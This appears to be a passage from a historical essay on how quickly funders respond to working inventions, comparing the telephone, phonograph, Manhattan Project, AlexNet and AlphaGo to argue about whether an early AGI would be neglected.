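The telephone was therefore not neglected. Bell's side was short of money for about two years, and in 1878 Hubbard still had to find the salary for a new general manager, Theodore Vail. During those two years, however, the richest company in the industry was paying for rival designs, and customers were asking for more telephones than Bell's workshop could supply. But people did not foresee how large the business would become.

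### The phonograph's lost decade

The phonograph grew out of Edison's work on the telegraph and telephone. A person spoke into a mouthpiece, and a needle pressed the vibrations into tinfoil wrapped around a turning cylinder. When the needle passed over the marks again, the machine reproduced the voice. Edison's machinist John Kruesi finished the first one in early December 1877, and Edison demonstrated it on 7 December at the New York office of *Scientific American*.

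Investors moved faster than they had for Bell. On 24 January 1878, less than seven weeks later, a group that included Gardiner Hubbard set up the Edison Speaking Phonograph Company. It paid Edison $10,000 for the right to make and sell the machine and promised him 20% of the profits. In April Edison showed the phonograph to the National Academy of Sciences and to President Hayes at the White House.

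Edison published a list of ten uses in the *North American Review* that summer:

1. taking dictation without a stenographer
2. recorded books for blind people
3. teaching elocution
4. reproducing music
5. a family record of voices, including the last words of the dying
6. music boxes and toys
7. clocks that announce the time in words
8. preserving the pronunciation of languages
9. recording teachers' explanations for pupils
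10. recording telephone conversations

The company made its money by exhibiting the phonograph, which audiences enjoyed hearing talk until the novelty wore off. In the autumn of 1878 Edison turned to electric light, and the phonograph got almost no attention, although it already worked. Financiers formed a company to back his lighting work that October, a year before he had a practical lamp, so they were funding a famous inventor's plan.

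Bell's fame as the inventor of the telephone helped to revive the phonograph. In 1880 the French government awarded him a prize of 50,000 francs, and he used the money to set up a laboratory in Washington with his cousin Chichester Bell and the instrument maker Charles Sumner Tainter. They built a rival machine, the graphophone, which cut its groove into wax instead of denting foil. They patented it in 1886 and offered to work with Edison. He refused, resumed work on his phonograph, and had an improved wax-cylinder machine by the summer of 1888.

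Large sums followed almost at once. In 1888 the businessman Jesse Lippincott agreed to pay about $500,000 for Edison's phonograph rights and also took control of sales of the graphophone. He leased both machines to offices for dictation, but the business did badly because the machines were awkward to use and stenographers resisted them. In November 1889 Louis Glass, who managed one of the regional companies, put a coin-operated phonograph in a San Francisco saloon. It took in more than $1,000 in about six months, and recorded music became the successful business.

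### Why the phonograph stalled

The common explanations are that the phonograph was too fragile, that people misjudged its use, and that Edison was busy. All three were true in 1879, so they are easy to confuse.

Edison's misjudgment of how the phonograph would be used is the weakest explanation for the pause in funding. He put dictation first and music fourth on his list of uses, so nobody had to discover music, though it later proved the better business in coin machines. Lippincott also committed his half a million dollars while still expecting to make money from dictation. Since investors resumed funding before anyone corrected the mistake, it can hardly have caused the pause. It explains much better why Lippincott's business failed.

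The fragility of the phonograph's tinfoil recordings explains much more of the lapse in investment. They lasted for only a few playings, and getting a clear sound from the machine took practice. No office could have used it for letters, and nobody could have sold recordings on tinfoil. Investment returned soon after wax made recordings more durable.

But fragility does not explain why the improvement took so long. The Washington laboratory was small and began with a prize worth about $10,000, the amount Edison had received for his rights in 1878. Once Edison returned to the phonograph, he built a much better machine in about a year, though he could draw on Bell and Tainter's work. He could probably have made large improvements in the early 1880s if he had tried. Most likely, the early business failed because of the foil, and Edison's absence determined how long it took to revive.

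The phonograph's history counts against Loosemore and Goertzel's contrast with the present. The phonograph already had the wide publicity they expect modern communication to provide, and investors arrived within weeks. Better publicity could not have made tinfoil recordings last longer or brought Edison back from his work on electric light. An owner can delay a working invention even when outsiders are keen on it, and sometimes does so deliberately, as Google later did with a chatbot.

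### Rosenberg on unforeseen uses

The economist Nathan Rosenberg offered a more general explanation of why people misjudge inventions. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, he argued that new uncertainties appear once a technology has been successfully introduced, and that most of them concern what it is for. He was arguing against a view he attributed to Joseph Schumpeter, that the first successful introduction settles the big uncertainties and leaves only imitation. Loosemore and Goertzel's argument is close to Schumpeter's view, since they expected a working AGI to remove the main doubt that kept money away.

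The laser is one of Rosenberg's best examples. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, at first refused to patent it, because light waves had never mattered to communications. Yet lasers with optical fibre later transformed the telephone network. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000. The lawyers' mistake was understandable, because an invention's usefulness may depend on another invention that does not yet exist. A laser was of little use to a telephone company without good fibre, and the fibre of the early 1960s was too crude.

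Rosenberg's other main reason is that new technologies usually arrive in a very primitive state. Before 1950 many people, including the head of IBM, thought that a few computers would satisfy the world's demand. One of the first electronic computers filled a room more than 100 feet long and depended on 18,000 vacuum tubes, which made it very unreliable. Rosenberg thinks the low forecasts were reasonable for machines like that, but the forecasters did not expect computers to become so much smaller, cheaper and more dependable.

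Rosenberg also uses the telephone as an example, but less convincingly. He treats Western Union's refusal as shortsighted and says that people at first saw the telephone mainly as a business instrument. But Hubbard was advertising lines to private homes in May 1877, and Western Union entered the business that same year. The telephone fits Rosenberg's point about primitive beginnings much better, since early instruments distorted speech and worked only over short distances. The telephone also needed exchanges. Western Union had a head start on these because the local telegraph systems it acquired had, as Blondheim told Broadband Breakfast, developed switching and private lines between homes and offices.

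Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal. He chose technologies that became very important, so all of them eventually got enough funding. His cases show that people are bad at predicting uses, but they are weaker evidence about whether bad predictions prevent funding. The laser, for example, got built even though the lawyers saw no use for it.

### Would people know what an AGI was for?

Rosenberg remarks that neither the laser nor electricity was an obvious substitute for anything that already existed. A human-level AGI would be an obvious substitute for human labor, since employers already pay people to write software, run experiments and answer letters, and know roughly what that work is worth. The first user of Loosemore and Goertzel's stricter kind of AGI would be the laboratory that built it.

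The phonograph shows why this may not be enough. It too was first advertised as a substitute for a human worker, the stenographer. People understood what that meant, but the machine was worse at the job. An early AGI could have the same problem if it cost too much or made too many mistakes.

B. V. Bowden raised the objection about cost on British television in 1962. Good recalled him saying that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought that for about twice the cost the same machine could probably become far more intelligent than any person. If he was right, investors in the first machine would be paying for the next one, so the first would not need to be profitable.

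A machine that makes mistakes can cost more than it saves, because a person has to check its work and redo the bad results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes a person an hour and costs $50. A machine attempts it for $10, a person spends half an hour checking the result, and 40% of the results are so bad that a person has to start again. The average cost is $10 plus $25 plus $20, or $55, which is more than the person alone would cost. If only 20% of the results are that bad, the average falls to $45 and the machine saves money.

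When a technology has a known job, investors can estimate how much an improvement would be worth. By the same calculation, halving the failures would save $10 on every task, which investors can compare with the cost of the research. Nobody could have made such a calculation about the laser in 1960. An AGI that was still too unreliable to sell could therefore attract a lot of money if investors expected it to improve. The phonograph's backers could have made a similar estimate for dictation, but they had no one working on the improvement.

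An early system might also turn out to be poor at the office work its makers had in mind and excellent at something they had never considered, just as the phonograph was better for entertainment in saloons than for dictation. Rosenberg gives a similar example from medicine, where doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions and later for more than 20 different ones. Misjudging the use could waste a lot of early investment, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the total, because investors can fund a wrong guess as easily as a right one.

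His strongest evidence of delay is the slow adoption of electric power. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around it, and only 25% of American factories used it in 1910, rising to 75% by 1930. Firms might be similarly slow to rearrange their work around an AGI. That would hurt funding only if investors lost patience before firms adapted, and a system that could improve its own design might shorten the wait.

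Rosenberg's account applies weakly to the machine that Loosemore and Goertzel described and more strongly to less capable systems. A system that can do only parts of many jobs is like the early computer, because its value depends on improvements that investors have to predict.

### The checklist for both inventions

| | Telephone | Phonograph |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | March 1876 in private, June 1876 before the exhibition judges | December 1877, at *Scientific American* |
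| First money afterwards | Hubbard and Sanders were already backing Bell; Western Union paid for rival designs from 1877 | $10,000 and 20% of profits, from the new company's investors in January 1878 |
| First large sum | $5 million in company capital by 1880, about four years later | About $500,000, which Lippincott agreed to pay in 1888, over ten years later |
| Did people who could pay see it? | Yes | Yes |
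| Did they believe it? | They believed that it worked, but many doubted that it was practical | Yes |
| Did they know of a use? | Yes, for business and private conversation | Yes, but they favoured dictation, which it did badly |
| Could the owner expect to profit? | Uncertain until the 1879 settlement | Only from exhibitions, until wax replaced foil |
| Could anyone afford the next stage? | Yes, though Bell's own company struggled | Yes, and it was cheap |
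| Did law and owner permit it? | Yes, subject to patent suits | Yes, but Edison was working on electric light |
| Length and cause of delay | One to two years: poor sound, short range and doubtful patents | Eight to ten years: fragile foil and an absent inventor |

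## Nuclear fission: from discovery to a national project

Loosemore and Goertzel expected governments to spare no effort once an AGI prototype came close to starting an intelligence explosion. The atomic bomb is the obvious historical comparison, because the United States spent heavily to get it before Germany did. The Americans also acted on less evidence than governments would have in Loosemore and Goertzel's scenario. They committed large sums in 1942 without a prototype, and the first bomb did not explode until July 1945.

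### From the discovery to the first $6,000

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called hopes of using atomic energy "moonshine". Just before Christmas 1938, in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei struck by neutrons broke into two roughly equal pieces. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that each split released an enormous amount of energy for a single nucleus. Frisch named the process fission.

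The split also released neutrons, usually two. If these split more nuclei, the reaction could sustain itself and might produce power if controlled or an explosion if not. *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010), reports that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news to America in January 1939.

Smyth recalls in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account, that American-born nuclear physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly knew what to do. So a small group of foreign-born physicists around the Hungarian Leo Szilard did most of the early lobbying. Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt in August 1939 about "extremely powerful bombs" and German research (*Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D Roosevelt*, 1939). The outbreak of war delayed the letter's delivery until 11 October,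 when the economist Alexander Sachs took it to the White House. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next day.

Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, which met on 21 October. On 1 November it recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments by Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi. The government made its first payment, $6,000, in February 1940, 14 months after the discovery. Private foundations paid for most of the university research in 1939 and 1940. Roosevelt had accepted the argument that Hitler must not get such a weapon first, so fear of a rival was a motive from the beginning, but it led to very little funding at this stage.

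He had some scientific reasons to be careful. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. By March 1940 American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, which makes up only one part in 140 of natural uranium. The common form, uranium-238, is chemically identical and only about 1% heavier, so the two are very hard to separate. With the equipment of 1940, one machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect a gram of uranium-235. According to an assessment that Smyth quotes, that spring's experiments had neither definitely proved nor disproved that a chain reaction was possible.

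### The estimate that changed officials' minds

In Britain, Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they put the critical mass, above which the metal explodes, at about a pound, and compared the energy of the explosion to that of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They could not estimate the cost but called it "certainly not prohibitive", and they admitted that they had no direct experiments to rely on. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) concludes that their figure for the critical mass was far too low but their analysis was fundamentally sound.

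Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone in Germany had the same idea for a bomb. But the relevant theory was all in print, no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, and the best reply was to threaten to use another one. They therefore wanted Britain to start work on one at once, even if it never meant to attack with it. This argument for racing doesn't require evidence that the rival is racing too.

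The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to study the idea. The committee began "with more skepticism than belief" (MAUD Committee, 1941), but in July 1941 it reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb equivalent to 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant producing enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It added that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no country would want to be without such a weapon.

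American scientists had meanwhile produced much vaguer advice. Vannevar Bush, the science administrator who had taken charge of the uranium work in June 1940, wanted to know whether it would be useful in a war that America might soon join. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Arthur Compton told him that a bomb might come sometime after the start of 1945, but gave no specific date. A second report in July predicted no immediate applications. A few days later Bush received a draft of the MAUD report, which gave the bomb's size, a production method, a price and a date.

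Bush went to Roosevelt on 9 October without waiting for the Academy's next review. Roosevelt told him to move fast on research and find out what a bomb would cost, but not to start production without further permission. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated in its report of 6 November that a separation plant would cost $50–100 million and the rest of the work about $30 million, and that bombs might be available in three or four years. The panel asked for only "some millions of dollars" immediately for trial equipment and physical tests. According to Smyth, Bush decided late in 1941 that the chance of a bomb during the war justified an "all out" effort. On 28 November, nine days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, he was already explaining why the programme needed a new organisation.

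The German danger had been part of the case since Einstein's letter. In 1941 the MAUD report added a definite estimate from scientists whom Bush and Roosevelt trusted, and this seems to have made the difference. It can't have been the only cause, because France had fallen and America was much closer to war than in 1939. But the two earlier reviews of 1941 came out under nearly the same conditions and did not persuade Bush. Goertzel's rich acquaintances never got an equivalent report.

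### Paying before the reactor worked

Money came quickly once America was at war. On 18 December 1941 the physicist Ernest Lawrence received $400,000 for his method of separating uranium with magnets. Roosevelt returned Bush's November report with a handwritten "OK", which Gosling dates to 19 January 1942. The physicist Cameron Reed suggests a different date, citing a letter Bush sent Roosevelt on 17 June.

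In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (9 March 1942), Bush wrote that he had sped up the work in every way possible. He thought a bomb could be ready in 1944. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence".

By May the scientists had four possible ways to make bomb material and could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. The proposed 1943 budget gave the Army about $54 million and left about $30 million for research and pilot plants. In November the project's leaders dropped one method and took the other three to full-scale production without first building pilot plants.

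One of the three was to make plutonium, another possible explosive, in a nuclear reactor, but nobody had a working reactor. The Army wanted the chemical company DuPont to build the plutonium plant. DuPont's managers pointed out that the chain reaction might not work and thought mass production by 1945 was unlikely. General Leslie Groves, who ran what was now the Manhattan Project, nevertheless told the company to begin design and construction on 1 December 1942. The next afternoon, under the stands of a Chicago sports field, Fermi's experimental reactor sustained a chain reaction at a power of half a watt.

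The largest approval came after Fermi's reactor experiment. On 15 December Bush estimated the total cost at about $400 million in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). He already had $85 million of Army construction funds and asked for another $315 million. Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December; Gosling gives the sum as $500 million. Gosling sees the approval as the consequence of commitments Roosevelt had made by January 1942. This seems right, because the choice of plants, the first $85 million and the order to DuPont all came before the reactor ran. Also, the most expensive plant, at $150 million, was for separating uranium by diffusion, which didn't depend on Fermi's experiment.

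The reactor demonstrated controlled power, not a bomb. Physicists told Bush's reviewers that uranium-235 was at least 95% likely to be explosive, and that they could be more certain only by testing a full explosive quantity, about 13 kilograms. The MAUD Committee had also warned that nobody could test the principle on a small scale. Bell could show investors a poor telephone and promise a better one, but nobody could build a small, weak atomic bomb to show Roosevelt, so he had to decide whether to fund the project on the basis of calculations.

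The calculations kept changing, mostly for the worse:

| Date and source | Material for one bomb | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940, Frisch and Peierls | About 0.5 kg | No figure |
| July 1941, MAUD Committee | About 11 kg | £5 million for a separation plant |
| November 1941, National Academy of Sciences | 2–100 kg | $80–130 million in all |
| December 1942, Bush's December report | At least 15 kg, and 25 kg for good efficiency | About $400 million in all |
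| End of the war, Gosling | | About $2.2 billion spent |

By December 1942, the estimated minimum amount of fissile material needed for a bomb had risen from one pound to about thirty, yet the commitment to the project had grown. The project ultimately cost $2.2 billion, more than five times what Vannevar Bush had told Roosevelt to expect. An estimate that high in 1941 might well have stopped it.

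### The race that most governments did not run

Bush called German progress "substantially unknown" and thought Germany might be six months or a year ahead. Gosling writes that the Germans were little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start, but the Allies only learned this in 1944. The Americans were therefore responding mostly to their own estimate of what Germany could do.

Scientists in every major power could read about fission in 1939, but only the United States was building full-scale bomb plants by the end of 1942. Germany occupied France in June 1940. Britain had made the decisive calculations but lacked the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival. The German government failed to settle on a coherent strategy, and Japan was short of materials. The Soviet programme grew towards the end of the war and produced its first successful test in 1949.

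These countries had no working bomb to look at before 1945, so their inaction does not refute Loosemore and Goertzel's claim about prototypes. But it does suggest that rivalry leads governments to fund a project only if they can afford to compete, and in this case only one could.

Sputnik is closer to what Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind, because the rival's achievement was public. The Soviet Union launched the satellite on 4 October 1957, and the United States created NASA in 1958. President Kennedy did not propose the larger commitment, landing a man on the Moon, until May 1961, more than three and a half years after Sputnik and six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth.

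### The runway and the 0.4% benchmark

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas used the Manhattan Project and Apollo as guides to what a state might spend on AGI. They put each at about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, equivalent to roughly $80 billion in 2020. Other large scientific projects cost far less. Building the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, cost an average of about $475 million a year, and the international fusion reactor ITER just under $2 billion a year. Levin and Maas attributed the difference to strategic urgency. They considered an AGI project on a scale like that of Manhattan or Apollo "effectively beyond the means of the private sector", although private spending on AI later passed their $80 billion benchmark.

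Two cases are weak evidence for a benchmark, and spending peaks only after a government has committed to a project. In 1942, the $85 million available was only about 0.05% of American output, but the government had already chosen its production methods and brought in the Army.

Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb to show how a problem's "surface area", meaning how much of it people can work on in parallel, can grow. They argue that if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 scientists had divided the problem into parts that teams could work on in parallel, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, and a large enough project could build a bomb.

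For AGI, Levin and Maas suggest looking for several signs of a runway:

- researchers can list the sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI
- they can estimate how much more ability they would get from more data, computing power or training time
- progress depends more on things money can buy, such as hardware, than on rare discoveries
- there are several ways round each likely obstacle
- tests give quick results
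- laboratories and governments suddenly change their spending or policies

The bomb project had several methods to try but few quick tests, because nobody could test a bomb before producing the material for one. A project can evidently be on the runway without showing every sign of it.

Levin and Maas describe three possibilities for AGI as of 2020:

1. The runway was still ahead, because researchers needed more basic discoveries first. Levin and Maas thought this the most likely.
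2. AI research was already on the runway. Existing methods might need only much larger models, more data and more computing power, and governments had either failed to notice or started in secret.
3. There would be no runway. One last discovery, costing almost nothing to apply, would turn existing systems into AGI. This would require a large overhang, a gap between what people could already build and what anyone had yet paid to build.

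They think the third possibility is unlikely because the closest precedents, from the Manhattan Project to the Large Hadron Collider, all needed large-scale engineering. But they drew these precedents from a list of very large projects, so the pattern was bound to appear. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in an ordinary laboratory, and Edison's machinist built the first phonograph in a workshop. They give no reason specific to AI, which would be a better basis for doubt.

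### Does low spending show that AGI is far away?

To choose between the first two possibilities, Levin and Maas relied partly on the low funding of AI laboratories in 2020, when five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion a year. They added that almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full engineering plan for AGI, and there were no credible rumours of a secret American or Chinese project. They called such behaviour a "fairly strong signal" that the runway was still ahead.

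Some invented numbers show how much this signal weakens if funders often miss opportunities. Suppose that an observer starts with a 30% belief that AGI is already on the runway. If funders would notice a runway 90% of the time and spend heavily, their failure to spend should reduce the observer's belief to about 4%. If they would notice only half the time, it falls to about 18%, and if they would notice one time in five, to about 26%, hardly lower than before. (This assumes that funders never spend heavily without a runway, though DARPA did something like that in the 1980s.)

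In June 1941, an observer with full access to American spending would have found modest research grants and a review in which experts expected no atomic bomb before 1945. The observer would naturally have concluded that a bomb was distant, but the Frisch–Peierls calculation was already 15 months old and the first explosion was four years away. Low spending was misleading, though only for a year or two, which is a fairly mild failure. From 1942 on, an observer without access would have done worse, because many Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making. Levin and Maas rely on AI research being much more open, which was reasonable in 2020.

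They recognise that companies and governments might all be overlooking a runway, and their second possibility includes this, but they consider it less likely. That judgement is defensible for estimating when AGI will arrive. But it can't help to decide whether an early AGI would be neglected, because it assumes that funders are alert. It is circular to infer from low spending that AGI was far off, and then observe that nobody has ever neglected an AGI that was close.

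Later spending doesn't show whether they were right about 2020 either. If scaling up the methods of that time eventually leads to AGI, the field was already on a path to it while funders were still holding back.

### The checklist for the atomic bomb

| | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|
| First demonstration | Fission in December 1938, a chain reaction in December 1942 and a bomb in July 1945 |
| First money afterwards | $6,000 from the US government in February 1940, 14 months after the discovery of fission |
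| First large sum | About $85 million from the US government in 1942, before the first reactor worked |
| Did people who could pay see it? | They saw calculations and laboratory results, but no bomb |
| Did they believe it? | Not enough to pay for a bomb until the MAUD report of July 1941 |
| Did they know of a use? | Yes, as a weapon and as a deterrent |
| Could the owner expect to profit? | The government wanted a military advantage, not a profit |
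| Could anyone afford the next stage? | The United States could; Britain could not during the war |
| Did law and owner permit it? | Yes, though Roosevelt held back production until 1942 |
| Length and cause of delay | About three and a half years from discovery to large funding: uncertain physics and, until 1941, no trusted estimate of size, cost and date |

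## AlexNet and AlphaGo: two AI demonstrations and who paid next

The backers of the atomic bomb had to rely on calculations, but AI researchers in the 2010s could show their funders working programs. AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs, won a public contest in 2012, and within months Google bought the company its three inventors had formed. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, and South Korea announced a large AI budget two days later. Each program did one kind of task, and neither was close to AGI, but these cases show how companies and governments reacted to a clear advance in AI.

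### What AlexNet did

AlexNet was a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain and made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. The first layer receives the pixels of a picture, and the last gives a score to each possible label.

The weights start out random, so the first guesses are no better than chance. During training the program compares each guess with the correct label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, usually by a method called backpropagation, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough examples the network can label pictures it has never seen, without being given rules for what a cat looks like. AlexNet was also "convolutional", meaning it looked for the same small patterns, such as edges,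 in every part of a picture.

The annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, tested how well programs could sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then ran them on new ones. A program could make five guesses about each picture, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong.

Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, invented AlexNet. The official results, ImageNet (2012), list an error rate of 15.3% for their best entry and 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from Tokyo. The winning entry had used extra training pictures. With only the supplied pictures, AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, which is a fairer comparison and still 37% fewer errors than the runner-up. The lead of about ten percentage points was easy to notice because the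 teams in second, third and fourth place were within one point of each other. A later analysis by the organisers, ImageNet (2013), found that AlexNet beat the runner-up in nearly all categories, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

### Ideas from the 1980s

Most of AlexNet's main ideas were more than 20 years old. Hinton had co-written a landmark paper on backpropagation in 1986, but according to a 3M blog post, AI researchers did not widely adopt the method until the 2010s. Yann LeCun, another neural network researcher, was using it to train convolutional networks in 1989. Critics of this work often refused even to consider it, according to VentureBeat.

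Some funders were more patient, including the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Do (2025) writes in *Reach 2025*, a profile of Hinton for CIFAR, that people doubted neural networks would ever work when he joined the organisation in 1987. He moved to Canada partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. In 2004 CIFAR launched a research programme that brought Hinton together with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award with him. This support helped a few people keep working on an unpopular idea, but it was tiny compared with what technology companies would soon pay.

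### The auction

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company called DNNresearch in 2012. They auctioned it that December during a conference at Lake Tahoe, about two months after the contest results. 3M names the bidders as Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu, and DeepMind, a young AI company in London.

Hinton told the story again in a conversation with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. In *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, the investor Jacobs (2025) describes moderating the talk. According to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, an unofficial summary, each bid had to be at least $1 million higher than the last. Hinton also said the three had formed a company because a buyer would pay about ten times as much for a company as it would in salaries.

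Google won with a bid of $44 million. *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (Hackford, 2021), a Computer History Museum article about a book by the reporter Cade Metz, gives that figure. It is unofficial, because the University of Toronto's announcement, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013), says that the parties did not disclose the terms. The reported price is more than 70 times the $600,000 that, according to the announcement, Google had recently given to Hinton's research group.

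The $44 million went to the owners rather than to research. Google helped neural networks more by providing computing power. Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, told MIT Technology Review in January 2014 that the company had offered Hinton the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. AlexNet had needed only two graphics chips and about a week of training.

### Google buys DeepMind

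DeepMind, a losing bidder for DNNresearch, was itself for sale a year later. Its founders openly aimed at general intelligence rather than a single application. In December 2013 they published a paper on a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen images and the score. Google bought the company on 26 January 2014.

Google did not announce a price for DeepMind, and reports differ. MIT Technology Review put it at more than $400 million. *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), published by USI, the Swiss university where one of the founders had earned his doctorate, put it at about $500 million. USI adds that Facebook had also wanted DeepMind and that Google reportedly offered better terms. Braun (2014) noted that technology companies had already invested heavily in this kind of research, but not in this price range.

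The Atari-playing program probably helped to sell DeepMind, but the paper about it is unlikely to have started the negotiations, since it came out only weeks before the sale. Google could have seen the program in private earlier. DeepMind had enough money to bid for DNNresearch a year before it published the Atari results, so some investors had backed it without a public demonstration. By then, a stated ambition to build AGI evidently did not deter every investor, though OpenCog still relied on small grants.

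Spending across the industry also rose. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) cites an estimate by the data firm Quid that technology giants spent some $8.5 billion on deals in 2015 as they raced to expand in AI, about four times as much as in 2010. AlexNet can't account for all of that, because companies were already spending roughly $2 billion two years before it appeared. It may mainly have changed what they bought.

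### AlphaGo and South Korea

DeepMind's next famous program, AlphaGo, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. It beat the European Go champion in private in October 2015, and DeepMind published that result in January 2016. The South Korean government made its announcement only in March, after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean and one of the greatest living players, four games to one in Seoul. Experts could judge the program from the January paper, but politicians evidently took more notice of a national hero's public defeat.

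The match ended on Tuesday, 15 March. That Thursday President Park Geun-hye held a "hastily-arranged" meeting with AI experts, according to The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*, and described AlphaGo as a wake-up call. The government said it would spend 1 trillion won, or about $840 million, on AI by 2020. Six large companies, including Samsung, LG and Hyundai, agreed to join a new private research centre. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* reports that each planned to invest about 3 billion won, or $2.5 million. Six companies are unlikely to have agreed on all this in two days, so at least part of the plan was probably in preparation before the match.

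Much of the trillion won wasn't new money either. In a 2016 study of where the money should go (*지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*), 이 (Dong-wook Lee), an analyst at a state research-planning institute, calculated what the government would have spent on existing trends. The government was already spending 135 billion won on AI and related fields in 2016, and at the expected growth rate it would have spent about 744 billion from 2016 to 2020. Only about 260 billion won of the promised trillion was therefore additional. At the exchange rate when the plan was announced, that is about $220 million over five years, or roughly half of what Google reportedly paid for DeepMind.

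The analyst also found that ministries and companies were competing fiercely for the money and some were presenting existing projects as AI. The government had budgeted little for machine learning, which AlphaGo relied on. The 2016 budget, set before the match, gave machine learning 2.9 billion won, about 2% of the total, and brain science 47.6 billion. Experts surveyed for the study rated machine learning the most important core AI technology, and the analyst recommended making it a priority for the additional money.

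In August the government also chose AI as one of five national growth projects, with a budget of 768 billion won. It is unclear how much of this overlapped with the March promise. The private research centre opened in October, according to SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute. South Korea did act after AlphaGo, but the headline figure makes its response look about four times as large as it was.

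### Did AlphaGo cause China's AI plan?

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set targets for the size of the AI industry rather than a single research budget, so its cost is hard to compare with South Korea's promise. Less than two months earlier, AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, three games to none. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment.

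The match against Ke Jie came too late to explain the plan, because a government is unlikely to write a national strategy in seven weeks. The match against Lee Sedol in Seoul is a more likely influence. The *New York Times* reported in July 2017 that, according to two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI, his defeat profoundly affected the country's politicians. This is the most direct evidence that AlphaGo influenced the plan, though both men worked in a field that stood to gain from the politicians' interest.

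But China already had an AI policy. SPRi's list of national strategies includes a three-year Chinese AI plan from May 2016, only two months after the Seoul match. The plan was part of "Internet Plus", a programme for bringing the internet into other industries that the government launched in 2015 and that already covered AI. Japan set up an AI strategy council in April 2016, and the United States published a national AI research plan that October, which gave Chinese officials a rival's strategy to respond to. AlphaGo may have made AI a higher priority in Beijing and helped supporters of AI win arguments. It probably did not start the policy, and the match against Ke Jie was little more than a convenient symbol for it.

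None of these governments was trying to build an AGI. Levin and Maas observed in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that in 2020 Chinese and American interest in AI was still largely in applications below human level, and that neither country seemed to fear being surprised by the other's AGI. AlphaGo convinced many people that AI mattered but not that AGI was feasible, so it was not an AGI Sputnik moment in Goertzel's sense.

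### Why the money followed so quickly

The ImageNet contest made AlexNet unusually easy to judge. Goertzel's potential donors had no simple way to assess his design, but anyone could compare 16% with 26%, and every team had faced the same pictures. The organisers had also withheld the correct labels for the test pictures, so a team could not get a good score by staging the demonstration well. An unsound method might look impressive in a video, but it would be very unlikely to win this contest by ten points.

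Competition among the four bidders then set the price. All of them could see the same results, and each had to worry about what the others would do with Hinton's team. If only one company had been interested, it could have offered the three academics ordinary jobs.

The buyers also knew what they wanted neural networks for. Hinton's students had been using them for speech recognition, and many researchers who saw the early results were excited but doubted that the method would work on realistic problems. Microsoft invited two of the students to test it. The University of Toronto's *Leading breakthroughs in speech recognition software at Microsoft, Google, IBM* describes how they successfully applied the method to much larger vocabularies during internships there, and how another student helped Google build it into its own system. In August 2012, before the ImageNet results, Vanhoucke (2012)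 announced in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* that Google had put the technology into the latest version of its Android phone software.

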